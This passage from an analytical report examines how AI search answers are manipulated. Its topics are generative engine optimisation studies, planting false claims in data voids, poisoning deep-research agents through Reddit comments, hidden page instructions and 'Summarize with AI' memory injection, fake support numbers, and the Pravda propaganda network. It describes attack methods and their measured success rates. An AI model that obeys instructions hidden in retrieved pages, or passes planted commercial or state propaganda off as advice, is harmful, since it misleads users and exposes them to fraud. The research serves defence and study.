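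Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain in these policies how much weight a vote carries, how they screen out suspicious votes, or whether they limit votes per account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for bursts of ratings, ratings at regular intervals, and unusual concentrations of ratings from one region. Those checks could catch a simple script, but a few hundred people voting for the Varnley at ordinary times would look much like satisfied customers.

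## Writing pages so that AI answers cite them

Votes and planted training text affect a model only after the developer trains it again. A company that wants AI to recommend it this month therefore works on the pages that AI search reads, which is the core of generative engine optimisation (GEO).

### From a question to a citation

The term GEO comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which also describes the steps of a typical AI search. For example, someone asks for the best kettle for hard water. A model rewrites the question as several simpler searches, perhaps "kettle limescale test" and "hard water kettle reviews". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each search, and the AI search product keeps a few of them. A model then writes an answer from their text and attaches citations to its sentences. The maker of the Varnley kettle has a different amount of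 influence at each step.

| Step | What the site owner can do |
|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Guess the likely searches and write pages that answer them |
| Search | Let search crawlers in, and earn links and a good ranking, as in SEO |
| Selection | Rank high enough to be among the few pages the product keeps |
| Writing | Change the page's wording, facts and layout |
| Citation | Make claims that are easy to lift out and attribute to the page |

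The first three steps determine whether the page reaches the model, and ordinary search rankings matter a great deal in those steps. PPC Land reports, citing court filings, that OpenAI buys scraped Google results in addition to building its own index. Yet most GEO research holds the set of retrieved documents fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. This isolates the effect of a page's wording but ignores whether the page would be retrieved.

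### Scoring a three-sentence answer

A conventional search engine lists pages in order, so a site owner can measure success by rank. An AI answer blends several pages into one text. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore defined position-adjusted word count, which gives a source credit for the words in every sentence that cites it and gives earlier sentences more weight:

score = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position / n))

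Here n is the number of sources. Sources cited for the same sentence split its words equally, and a final scaling makes all the scores in an answer add up to 100%. Suppose the answer about kettles has three sentences and three sources:

| Sentence | Source | Words | Weight | Words × weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A magazine's kettle test | 20 | 0.717 | 14.3 | 47% |
| 2 | Varnley's product page | 10 | 0.513 | 5.1 | 17% |
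| 3 | A forum thread | 30 | 0.368 | 11.0 | 36% |

The forum thread accounts for half the words but ranks second because its sentence comes last. Earlier sentences get more weight on the assumption that people are more likely to read the beginning of an answer. The content of the sentences doesn't affect the score, so Varnley's page would get the same 17% even if the model cited it for the kettle's short guarantee.

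### Quotations and statistics

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries and stored the text of the top five Google results for each. For each of the 1,000 test queries, they chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in various ways, and had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the query from all five pages. The chosen page had an average share of 19.3% without rewriting.

Adding quotations to a page raised its share to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, smoother prose to 24.7%, and citations of credible sources to 24.6%. A more authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and stuffing the page with keywords from the query, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

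These results are the basis for much of the advice that GEO companies now give, but the benchmark fixed the five sources in advance, so it measured only how much of an answer drew on a page the model was already reading. A rewritten page stayed among the five however the changes might have affected its Google ranking, and a page ranked sixth could not have gained a citation by adding quotations.

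It also didn't require the additions to be true. In one published example, the rewrite inserts "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into a sentence that had no figures, and gives no source. A site owner who follows the advice honestly has to find a real statistic, which takes more work, and the real figure might be less striking.

When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115.1% and the top page's fell by 30.3%. They argue that GEO could help small sites compete with large ones. That may be true for small sites that already rank in the top five, though a percentage gain looks large when the starting share is small.

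### Whether rewriting moves a page up

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, retested most of these rewriting techniques but measured success by how many places earlier a model cited a document after the rewrite. Their benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They also tested two techniques of their own, combining the existing methods and putting a summary for the model at the top of the document.

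The table gives the average number of places gained when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. For the last row, the researchers left the text unchanged and moved the document to the top of the list the model reads.

| Change to one document | Shop products | Web questions | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Add statistics | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| Put a summary at the top | +0.36 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
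| Move it to first place in the model's input | +2.77 | +0.87 | +1.54 |

Only three combinations of technique and subject gave a statistically significant gain, all for shop products or video games. No combination gave a significant gain when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. Even the summary, the most successful technique, left 61.0% of shop products where they were and moved 12.8% down.

A page's position in the model's input mattered far more. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, because a better search ranking can put a page nearer the top of that input. They moved the documents by hand, so the experiment measured the effect of a high position but did not test how to get one.

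The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In the kettle example, if the model wrote 20 words about Varnley instead of 10, the product page's share would rise from 17% to 29%, but the page would still be the second source cited. Aggarwal and colleagues would count that as a large gain, and Puerto and colleagues would count it as none. Puerto and colleagues also say that the earlier study's position-sensitive scores support their own finding. That is harder to accept, because quotations raised the position component from 19.3 to 27.3. But a page could get that increase from extra citations later in the answer, so the results can still both be right. Quotations may well get a page more space in an answer without making it the model's first choice, and a kettle maker mostly wants to be the first choice.

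Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing documents used the same technique. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more documents used it, and approached zero when all of them did. An answer has only one first citation, so one page can move up only if another moves down. The first kettle makers to add summaries may benefit, but once they all have summaries, none has an advantage and all have paid for the rewriting. The equilibrium models of competing publishers also assume a fixed amount of credit.

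### Text tuned to one list of products

A seller can get much larger effects by tailoring text to a particular question and set of rivals. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this, called CORE, in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected Amazon's top ten results for each of 3,000 products in 15 categories and gave each list to a model to rank. They then added text to the description of the last product on the list and had the model rank the list again.

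Without the added text, the models largely kept Amazon's order, so the product listed last never reached the top five. With the most effective kind of text, that product ranked first 80.3% of the time and in the top five 91.4% of the time. The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced.

Jin and colleagues compared three kinds of text. The first was a string of characters that software had optimised against a small open model. It put the product first only about a third of the time and was easy to detect, because its perplexity was 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary descriptions. The second was an argument comparing the product with its rivals, and the third was written like a customer's review. A model drafted both of these, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking and had a model revise the draft until the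 ranking was close to the one they wanted. Both kinds put the product first around 80% of the time or more on most models, and the review-style text had nearly normal perplexity.

C-SEO Bench found almost no effect from rewriting, but its rewrites were general improvements that took no account of the competing products, and nobody revised them after seeing the result. CORE's products also started in last place, so they could rise nine places. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that when scores are compared across such benchmarks, a method can look better because it had more freedom to edit. They propose that every test specify which part of a page may change, what kind of edit is allowed, what the edit is meant to signal (such as authority or relevance), and whether the model received the edited pages directly or had to retrieve them.

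CORE gave its models lists of ten products that Amazon's search had already found, and did not test whether the added text would change a product's place in that search. Only one seller in each list used the method. If all ten used it, only one could come first, so the others could not also reach the 80% success rate.

The review-style text is also hard to call innocent optimisation, since it describes a purchase that nobody made. The method has nevertheless moved towards commercial use. According to the University of Illinois project page, a GEO platform called TopCited.AI grew out of the lab's work and applies CORE.

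### How often assistants mention a brand

Experiments with fixed sources can't show how visible real companies are in AI answers. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 102,025 responses about 102 brands, collected from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok between March and May 2026. The data come from Ranqo, a company that sells AI visibility tracking, which Kumar co-founded and has a stake in. The brands are not a representative sample, and Ranqo has not released the data.

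The main result uses questions that don't name the brand, such as "best running shoes", from each brand's first round of tracking.

| Type of brand | Number of brands | Share of answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Household names, such as Nike | 11 | 73% |
| Established mid-sized or regional brands | 36 | 44% |
| Small and niche brands | 55 | 11% |

Kumar sorted the brands by their Wikipedia articles, press coverage and funding or revenue, which are all signs of how much other people write about a company. The table therefore shows the size of the advantage we would expect famous brands to have, but not its cause. Some of it may come from training, because Ranqo turned on web search for ChatGPT and Claude only about once a week per brand, and otherwise they answered from their parameters alone.

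Visibility was also stable. Across repeated tests, the assistant never mentioned the brand for 63.2% of combinations of brand, question and assistant, and always mentioned it for another 14.3%. Few of the brands had tried to change their visibility during the study, so this stability is weak evidence on whether GEO works. Kumar plans a randomised trial to find out.

In answers that mentioned a brand, the assistants cited the brand's own website in only 2.9% of citations. Other companies' sites received 75.2%, YouTube and other video 4.2%, Reddit and other forums 3.3%, and Wikipedia and similar reference sites 2.6%. Some of the gap between the brand and other companies exists because many companies share the citations, so the brand's low share is less discouraging for anyone rewriting a product page than it looks. If 27 companies in a market, including the brand, split the citations to company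 sites equally, each would get about 2.9% of all citations.

Ranked "best of" lists were the most cited type of page, with 21% of all citations. Kumar considers them the most valuable target for a brand because assistants can reuse one list in answers to many questions. This also gives companies a reason to publish such lists themselves.

An AI answer can recommend a product without citing a source. In an earlier Ranqo study of customer-management software, Perplexity included source links in 95% of its answers, compared with 15% for ChatGPT and 10% for Claude. A user who gets no link can't see that the praise came from a competitor's blog or from the company itself.

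### The GEO trade

SEO agencies now sell GEO as well. PPC Land, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from January 2026, describes the methods of Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage. Many of his clients are little-known makers of specialised products, such as industrial fittings and hot tubs. To promote a client, the agency places what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to other clients. Calling a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica" on several company blogs can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first recommendation for people with sciatica.

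Bailyn says that 44% of his clients' referrals now come from AI platforms, and that a year earlier 90% came from Google. Chatbots also tend to name him or his company when users ask for leading authorities on GEO, which promotes his business but is poor evidence of expertise.

The method works best where little else has been written. A company selling hot tubs for sciatica faces much less competing text than one selling running shoes. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compares a model to a human expert, whose mind is harder to change on a familiar subject. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop describing the client as based in China, but the agency could not overcome existing coverage of the client's origins in major news outlets.

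Other firms sell tools that track how brands appear in AI answers. Adobe and Amplitude both launched one in late 2025. The founder of a similar tool, Lorelight, closed it that October after concluding that there was "no secret formula" and that visible brands simply had good content, a strong reputation and coverage in respected publications. Ranqo's software writes articles full of quotable statistics, based on the gains that Aggarwal and colleagues reported, but Kumar says the company hasn't yet established that these articles increase citations.

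### Access or manipulation

Aleyda Solis, who founded the GEO agency Orainti, complained that the *Journal* had not distinguished brands that deserve to appear in an answer from those that don't. On this view, GEO for a deserving brand just makes accurate information easier to find. Kumar makes a similar distinction, and says Ranqo recommends only improvements to page quality and refuses requests for hidden text.

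But the seller usually decides what its product deserves. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper, objects to undisclosed commercial influence becoming part of an answer's evidence and reasoning. That objection applies even when the product is as good as the seller says. If one agency places praise for the same hot tub on ten blogs, the posts look like ten independent opinions, and neither the model nor the buyer can tell that they aren't.

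Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan used game theory to study when "synthetic content" harms buyers, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* Synthetic content means favourable mentions that a company creates for AI to read, such as a top-ten list that favours its publisher's own products or a forum question that the company answers from a second account.

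In the model, a company sells a product of either high or low quality. A good product attracts genuine praise, while a poor one needs synthetic content before the AI will recommend it. Buyers learn of the product from the AI, then investigate it themselves. If they discover the praise was synthetic, they think less of the product, whatever its quality.

The effect of synthetic content on buyers depends on how bad the low-quality product is. If that product is terrible, allowing synthetic content harms buyers, and a good company caught using it risks being mistaken for a terrible one. If the product is only mediocre, synthetic content can help buyers discover good products that few people have written about, so a complete ban could leave buyers worse off.

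The more favourable result depends on buyers checking what the AI tells them. In the researchers' model, people can detect synthetic praise when they check, but someone who buys the first kettle an assistant names skips that stage. The researchers also distinguish synthetic content from fake reviews because companies write it for AI and not directly for consumers. That distinction seems weak when the assistant passes the content on to consumers as advice.

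Most people would agree about the extreme cases. Chinese commentators use "poisoning" to mean flooding the web with false information to create an apparent consensus. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a television demonstration involving a fitness wristband that did not exist.

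## Planting false claims where AI search looks

One person with a website can get an invented fact into AI answers. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal site that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. He put himself first, ahead of some real colleagues, who had given permission, and people he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

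Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI kept naming Germain as the champion. By then his BBC article and a couple of blog posts had repeated the original claim. Germain thinks they strengthened the claim in search, even though the BBC article said it was untrue.

His own page had no such competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show a flat line for searches on the topic, which made the topic easy to dominate. To make ChatGPT call him the best technology reporter, he would have had to outweigh everything written about all the others.

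The SEO software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread conflicting stories about it across the web, and put 56 questions to eight AI tools. Almost every tool used the false stories, although the brand's official FAQ explicitly denied them, PPC Land reports. But a new company has no reputation, so a search tool has little basis for ranking its FAQ above other pages. AI tools might give more weight to a well-known company's denial.

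### A made-up concept and ten AI tools

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger live test on ten AI search tools. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and six serve the Chinese-language web. The researchers first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. Each tool's 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of a tool's ten most cited sites.

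The researchers then published 27 articles on nine of these open platforms, covering three topics. Every article contained invented names, phrases or figures, so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even without a citation. They questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited it | Later answers that cited it | Later answers that repeated an invented detail |
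|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| A made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion in an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited a planted article, starting from the day each first did so. Across all tools and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

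All four English-web tools cited the made-up concept within a week. Southern (2026) reported this result to the SEO trade in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Only Perplexity cited the opinion, and none cited the product.

The product was as new to the web as the concept, so novelty alone doesn't guarantee success. The questions about the concept started with what it was, which only the planted articles could answer. For the product, the questions were about what would suit a buyer, so existing products were also possible answers. This difference seems the most likely explanation, but Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

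They also planted three posts on each of ten more invented topics, including products, places and food. Nine of the ten topics reached at least one tool, and the most successful reached eight. Of all answers, 32.4% cited a planted post.

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons of closely matched articles, the one on a frequently cited platform always appeared in AI answers first. The best result on a rarely cited platform took 20 posts. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts brought no citation within a week. Posting more on a popular platform helped, but with diminishing returns. Topics with 20 articles received only 5.3 times as many citations as a topic with one. Each quantity involved a different topic, so some of that difference may have come from the topics themselves.

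The researchers deleted all the articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was still citing the made-up concept when the test ended four days later. The tools may have kept stored copies or been slow to update their indexes.

### Why gaps in coverage matter

Planted text has the least competition on topics few other people have written about, as with the hot tubs for sciatica. An invented phrase is the extreme case. If someone asks whether Varnley's "triple-soft" heating plate is safe, and Varnley made up that phrase last week, the only matching pages may be Varnley's own, and the model can't have learned anything about the phrase in training.

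A data void is a search for which little or no relevant and reliable material exists. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and filled each with a single page. Some pages defined a new term, gave an outdated term a new meaning, or reworded a familiar concept. Others attached a false claim to a recent event or supported an invented conspiracy theory. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers.

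The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The age and standing of the website made the biggest difference:

| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old, with links from elsewhere | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| A new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| A new site left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

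This may explain why Germain's page succeeded while 40 posts on a self-hosted site failed, if his site had built up some standing in search over the years.

False claims about recent events were the most likely to appear, with about 3.6 times the average odds. Conspiracy theories were the least likely, with about 0.3 times the average odds, perhaps because the models respond more cautiously to loaded questions. Adding statistics, citations and the other features that GEO guides recommend had no detectable effect. The study was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller increase.

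Asking sceptical questions did little to protect users from planted pages. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, compared with 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones. Sceptical questions had a larger effect on warnings. Among answers that drew on a planted page, 41% expressed some doubt about the material when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

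All of this assumes that the user already knows the planted words. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children won't come across a page about one invented supplement, but might look it up after seeing its name on a forum. An attacker therefore has to spread the name first, and Guerra and colleagues did not test how difficult that is. They also did not test topics that already have plenty of coverage. The weak results for Liu and colleagues' opinion articles suggest that a planted page would do much worse on those topics.

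### Editable pages that keep coming up

An attacker can also get a false claim into the answers to popular questions by adding text to a page that AI tools already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied this approach in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. An outsider can't predict the searches, but the searches often lead to the same few pages.

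The researchers asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. The topics included cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch. All three systems used Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini, a model that is now well behind the best. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved contained user-generated content, and more than half of those were on Reddit.

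The researchers measured how widely useful each page would be to an attacker by its recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions in the topic that retrieve it / all questions in the topic

For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that came up for two or more questions. In OmniThink, one YouTube video came up for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic, giving it a recurrence of 1. The agents read only the text on such pages, including descriptions and comments. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so one comment could affect both.

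Zhang and colleagues altered the pages only in simulation. For each topic, they chose the editable page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. When the chosen page was among them, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. The added words promoted an invented business or product.

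They measured three outcomes separately. Exposure means that the altered snippet reached the agent, citation that the report cited the page, and mention that the report named the invented business or product. No report mentioned it without exposure, so

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
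| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The invented business or product name appeared in 38–51% of reports when the agent received the altered snippet, and in 22–37% of reports overall. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the snippet, but included the name in only half of those reports.

Altering more pages mainly increased exposure to planted text. When the researchers altered every page from one forum community per topic, STORM received planted text in 90.3% of its runs, and 51.4% of its reports mentioned the invented name.

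The topic also made a large difference. Once exposed, the systems mentioned an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up during the attack, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

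These simulations favor the attacker because a search engine chooses what goes into a snippet and may well leave out a new comment. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The planted text made up no more than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet they still mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of exposed runs. Neither experiment accounted for moderators, who might delete a comment before any search engine indexed it.

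After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were attempting this kind of manipulation. 404 Media reports that Reddit's r/biohackers community banned discussion of peptides because companies had flooded it with inauthentic promotion.

The Cornell team then tested 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements, most of which US regulators have not approved. This time the planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached Co-STORM on 99 questions, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, named the compound. The researchers counted recommendations by searching for that name, so the 46 may include passing mentions.

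The researchers put the original 176 questions to two commercial agents and examined the citations, but they didn't attack any commercial system, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much harder to reach this way, although it might read forum pages without citing them.

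### Instructions in pages and buttons

Retrieval poisoning can also use instructions hidden in a web page, such as one to recommend a product and disparage its rivals. The model receives both the page and the user's question as tokens and doesn't always treat them differently, so it may follow an instruction in the page as if the user had written it.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) call this a preference manipulation attack in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They demonstrated it on the search engines Bing and Perplexity and on plugins for GPT-4 and Claude. As Liu and colleagues note, such work begins after the model has the attacker's text, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get a page into the search results.

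The attack creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by attacking but all of them end up worse off when everyone does. Suppose Varnley and a rival each win 50 of every 100 buyers when neither hides instructions in its pages. If only one does, it wins 80 and the other wins 10. If both do, the answers become so unreliable that many people stop using them, and each company wins 30. Varnley therefore wins more buyers by attacking whether the rival holds back (80 instead of 50) or attacks too (30 instead of 10). The rival faces the same choice, so both attack and each ends up with 30. A company that then stops alone falls to 10, which gives the search company good reason to block such instructions for everybody.

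An instruction can last longer if it gets into an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user across conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as one to recommend.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, when the finance chief has forgotten the click, the assistant strongly recommends a cloud provider, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Deleting the blog post would not help, because the recommendation is now in the assistant's memory.

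AI CERTS's *Recommendation Poisoning Threatens AI Rankings* reports that Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries during two months of research. These figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether it changed a later answer. The method also reaches only people who click, one at a time, whereas a planted comment can affect anyone whose question retrieves it. But the people who click on a company's blog are often the ones the company most wants to reach.

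### Fake call centres and shops

Fraudsters can profit from planting a single false detail, such as a phone number. A traveller with a cancelled flight might ask AI search for the airline's support line, call the number in the answer and give card details to a fraudster. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that travellers have lost thousands of dollars to fake call centres whose numbers Google displayed.

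According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini have also directed people to fake call centres, including some that posed as banks. One campaign of fake support numbers, reported in September 2026, became known as "Dark Sourcery".

Phone numbers suit this kind of fraud because a false number looks just like a real one, and the victim can call it without opening the page it came from. Many companies also make their support lines hard to find, and few genuine pages may answer a narrow question, such as how to correct a name on a ticket by phone. If so, fraudsters are exploiting the same gaps in coverage as the hot-dog ranking did.

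TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fraudulent shopping sites in ChatGPT's results. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. These cases show that planted material has reached the public in areas where it can do harm, but they don't establish what share of AI answers contain it or how many victims would have found the same false number through an ordinary search.

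Some companies sell this kind of manipulation as a service. China's annual consumer-rights gala, a television programme that exposes business malpractice, featured one of these companies in March 2026. The imaginary wristband in Caixin Global's report came from its demonstration.

Liu and colleagues bought a similar service to test it. They invented a medical imaging technique, posed as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication, and paid a Chinese provider $14. Within 28 minutes, the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

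The provider had an easy task because no one else had written about the technique, and a single purchase isn't enough to establish how often such services succeed. The researchers found 13 providers advertising this or a closely related service, and eight of those providers targeted the Chinese market. Outsiders can't easily trace the providers' work, because an AI answer shows at most a link to the post, and the post needn't disclose that anyone paid for it.

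## State propaganda aimed at chatbots

Propagandists publish far more than the $14 posting service does. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that use software to translate pro-Kremlin articles and Telegram posts into dozens of languages and republish them. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

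Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but that doesn't prove the network influenced them. The model may have learned the claim from Russian state media during training, a search may have found it on an unrelated site, or the chatbot may have accepted a false assumption in the question.

### A network with few readers

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, makes the main case that the network is aimed at machines. The US nonprofit counted 97 distinct sites targeting places from Estonia to South Sudan and subjects such as NATO. None published original articles.

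To estimate the network's output, the researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in early 2025. They found 2,134, which they scaled up to about 20,000 articles every two days across the network, or more than 3.6 million a year. The annual figure is an extrapolation, though people often quote it as a count for 2024. More than half of the sampled articles came from one Serbian-language site. The estimate is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

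Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the network's typical Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and the translations contain obvious mistakes. Yet the network uses search engine optimization and copies the same article across many addresses. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was most likely software, such as search crawlers and programs that collect training data. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning placing content to make language models more likely to reproduce a particular narrative. Others now use the term for retrieval poisoning as well.

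This evidence is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project also considers two other motives that could operate alongside the first: ensuring that people see the claims somewhere, and making the claims more believable by repeating them in many places. The sites might also be bad simply because they are cheap. The project dates the network to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates it to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

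Some propagandists certainly hope to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

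### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim to them in three ways. The "innocent" question was neutral, and the "leading" question was worded as if the claim were true. The "malign" question was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards.

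Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern, to allow for random variation and differences between locations.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
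| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda sites, but in NewsGuard's, the chatbots repeated false claims more than six times as often. A third of NewsGuard's questions were malign, so a chatbot that complied with all of those and debunked everything else would also have scored 33%. The chatbots failed on other questions too, and six of the ten accepted the false assumption in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", though Truth Social was never available in Ukraine. But NewsGuard reports only a combined figure, so we can't tell from the 33% how often an ordinary question would get a false answer.

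*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that almost a fifth of four chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share varied with the wording of the questions, from just over 10% for neutral ones to about 25% for malicious ones, according to the Odessa Journal. The same chatbots could therefore cite these sources more than twice as often in a test made up entirely of malicious questions as in one made up of neutral questions.

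The subject of the question matters too. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question, each of which produced 32 answers:

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Answers that linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 0 of 96 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 14 of 160 |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda-linked stories | 5 | 20 of 160 |

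But the choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 answers that confirmed a false claim had been replies to NewsGuard's five questions, they would make up only 13% of those replies. The stricter scoring and different selection of chatbots probably explain much of the rest.

### Missing coverage or manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have linked to Pravda sites in response to all kinds of questions. Because the links appeared only for obscure questions, they blame data voids, which are gaps in reliable coverage. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, had already made a similar argument in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

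A chatbot may be unable to open good coverage of a subject even when plenty exists for human readers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, points out in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while Russian and Chinese state media are free to read.

The pattern of links doesn't rule out manipulation, though. Planted pages also do best where they have little competition, so successful retrieval poisoning would produce much the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would be more selective. But a network that republishes indiscriminately will fill some of these voids without targeting them, and that may satisfy its managers.

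The links also don't show that Pravda's articles changed the models' parameters, only that a search found the pages. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that linked to Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

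### Larger audits in 2026

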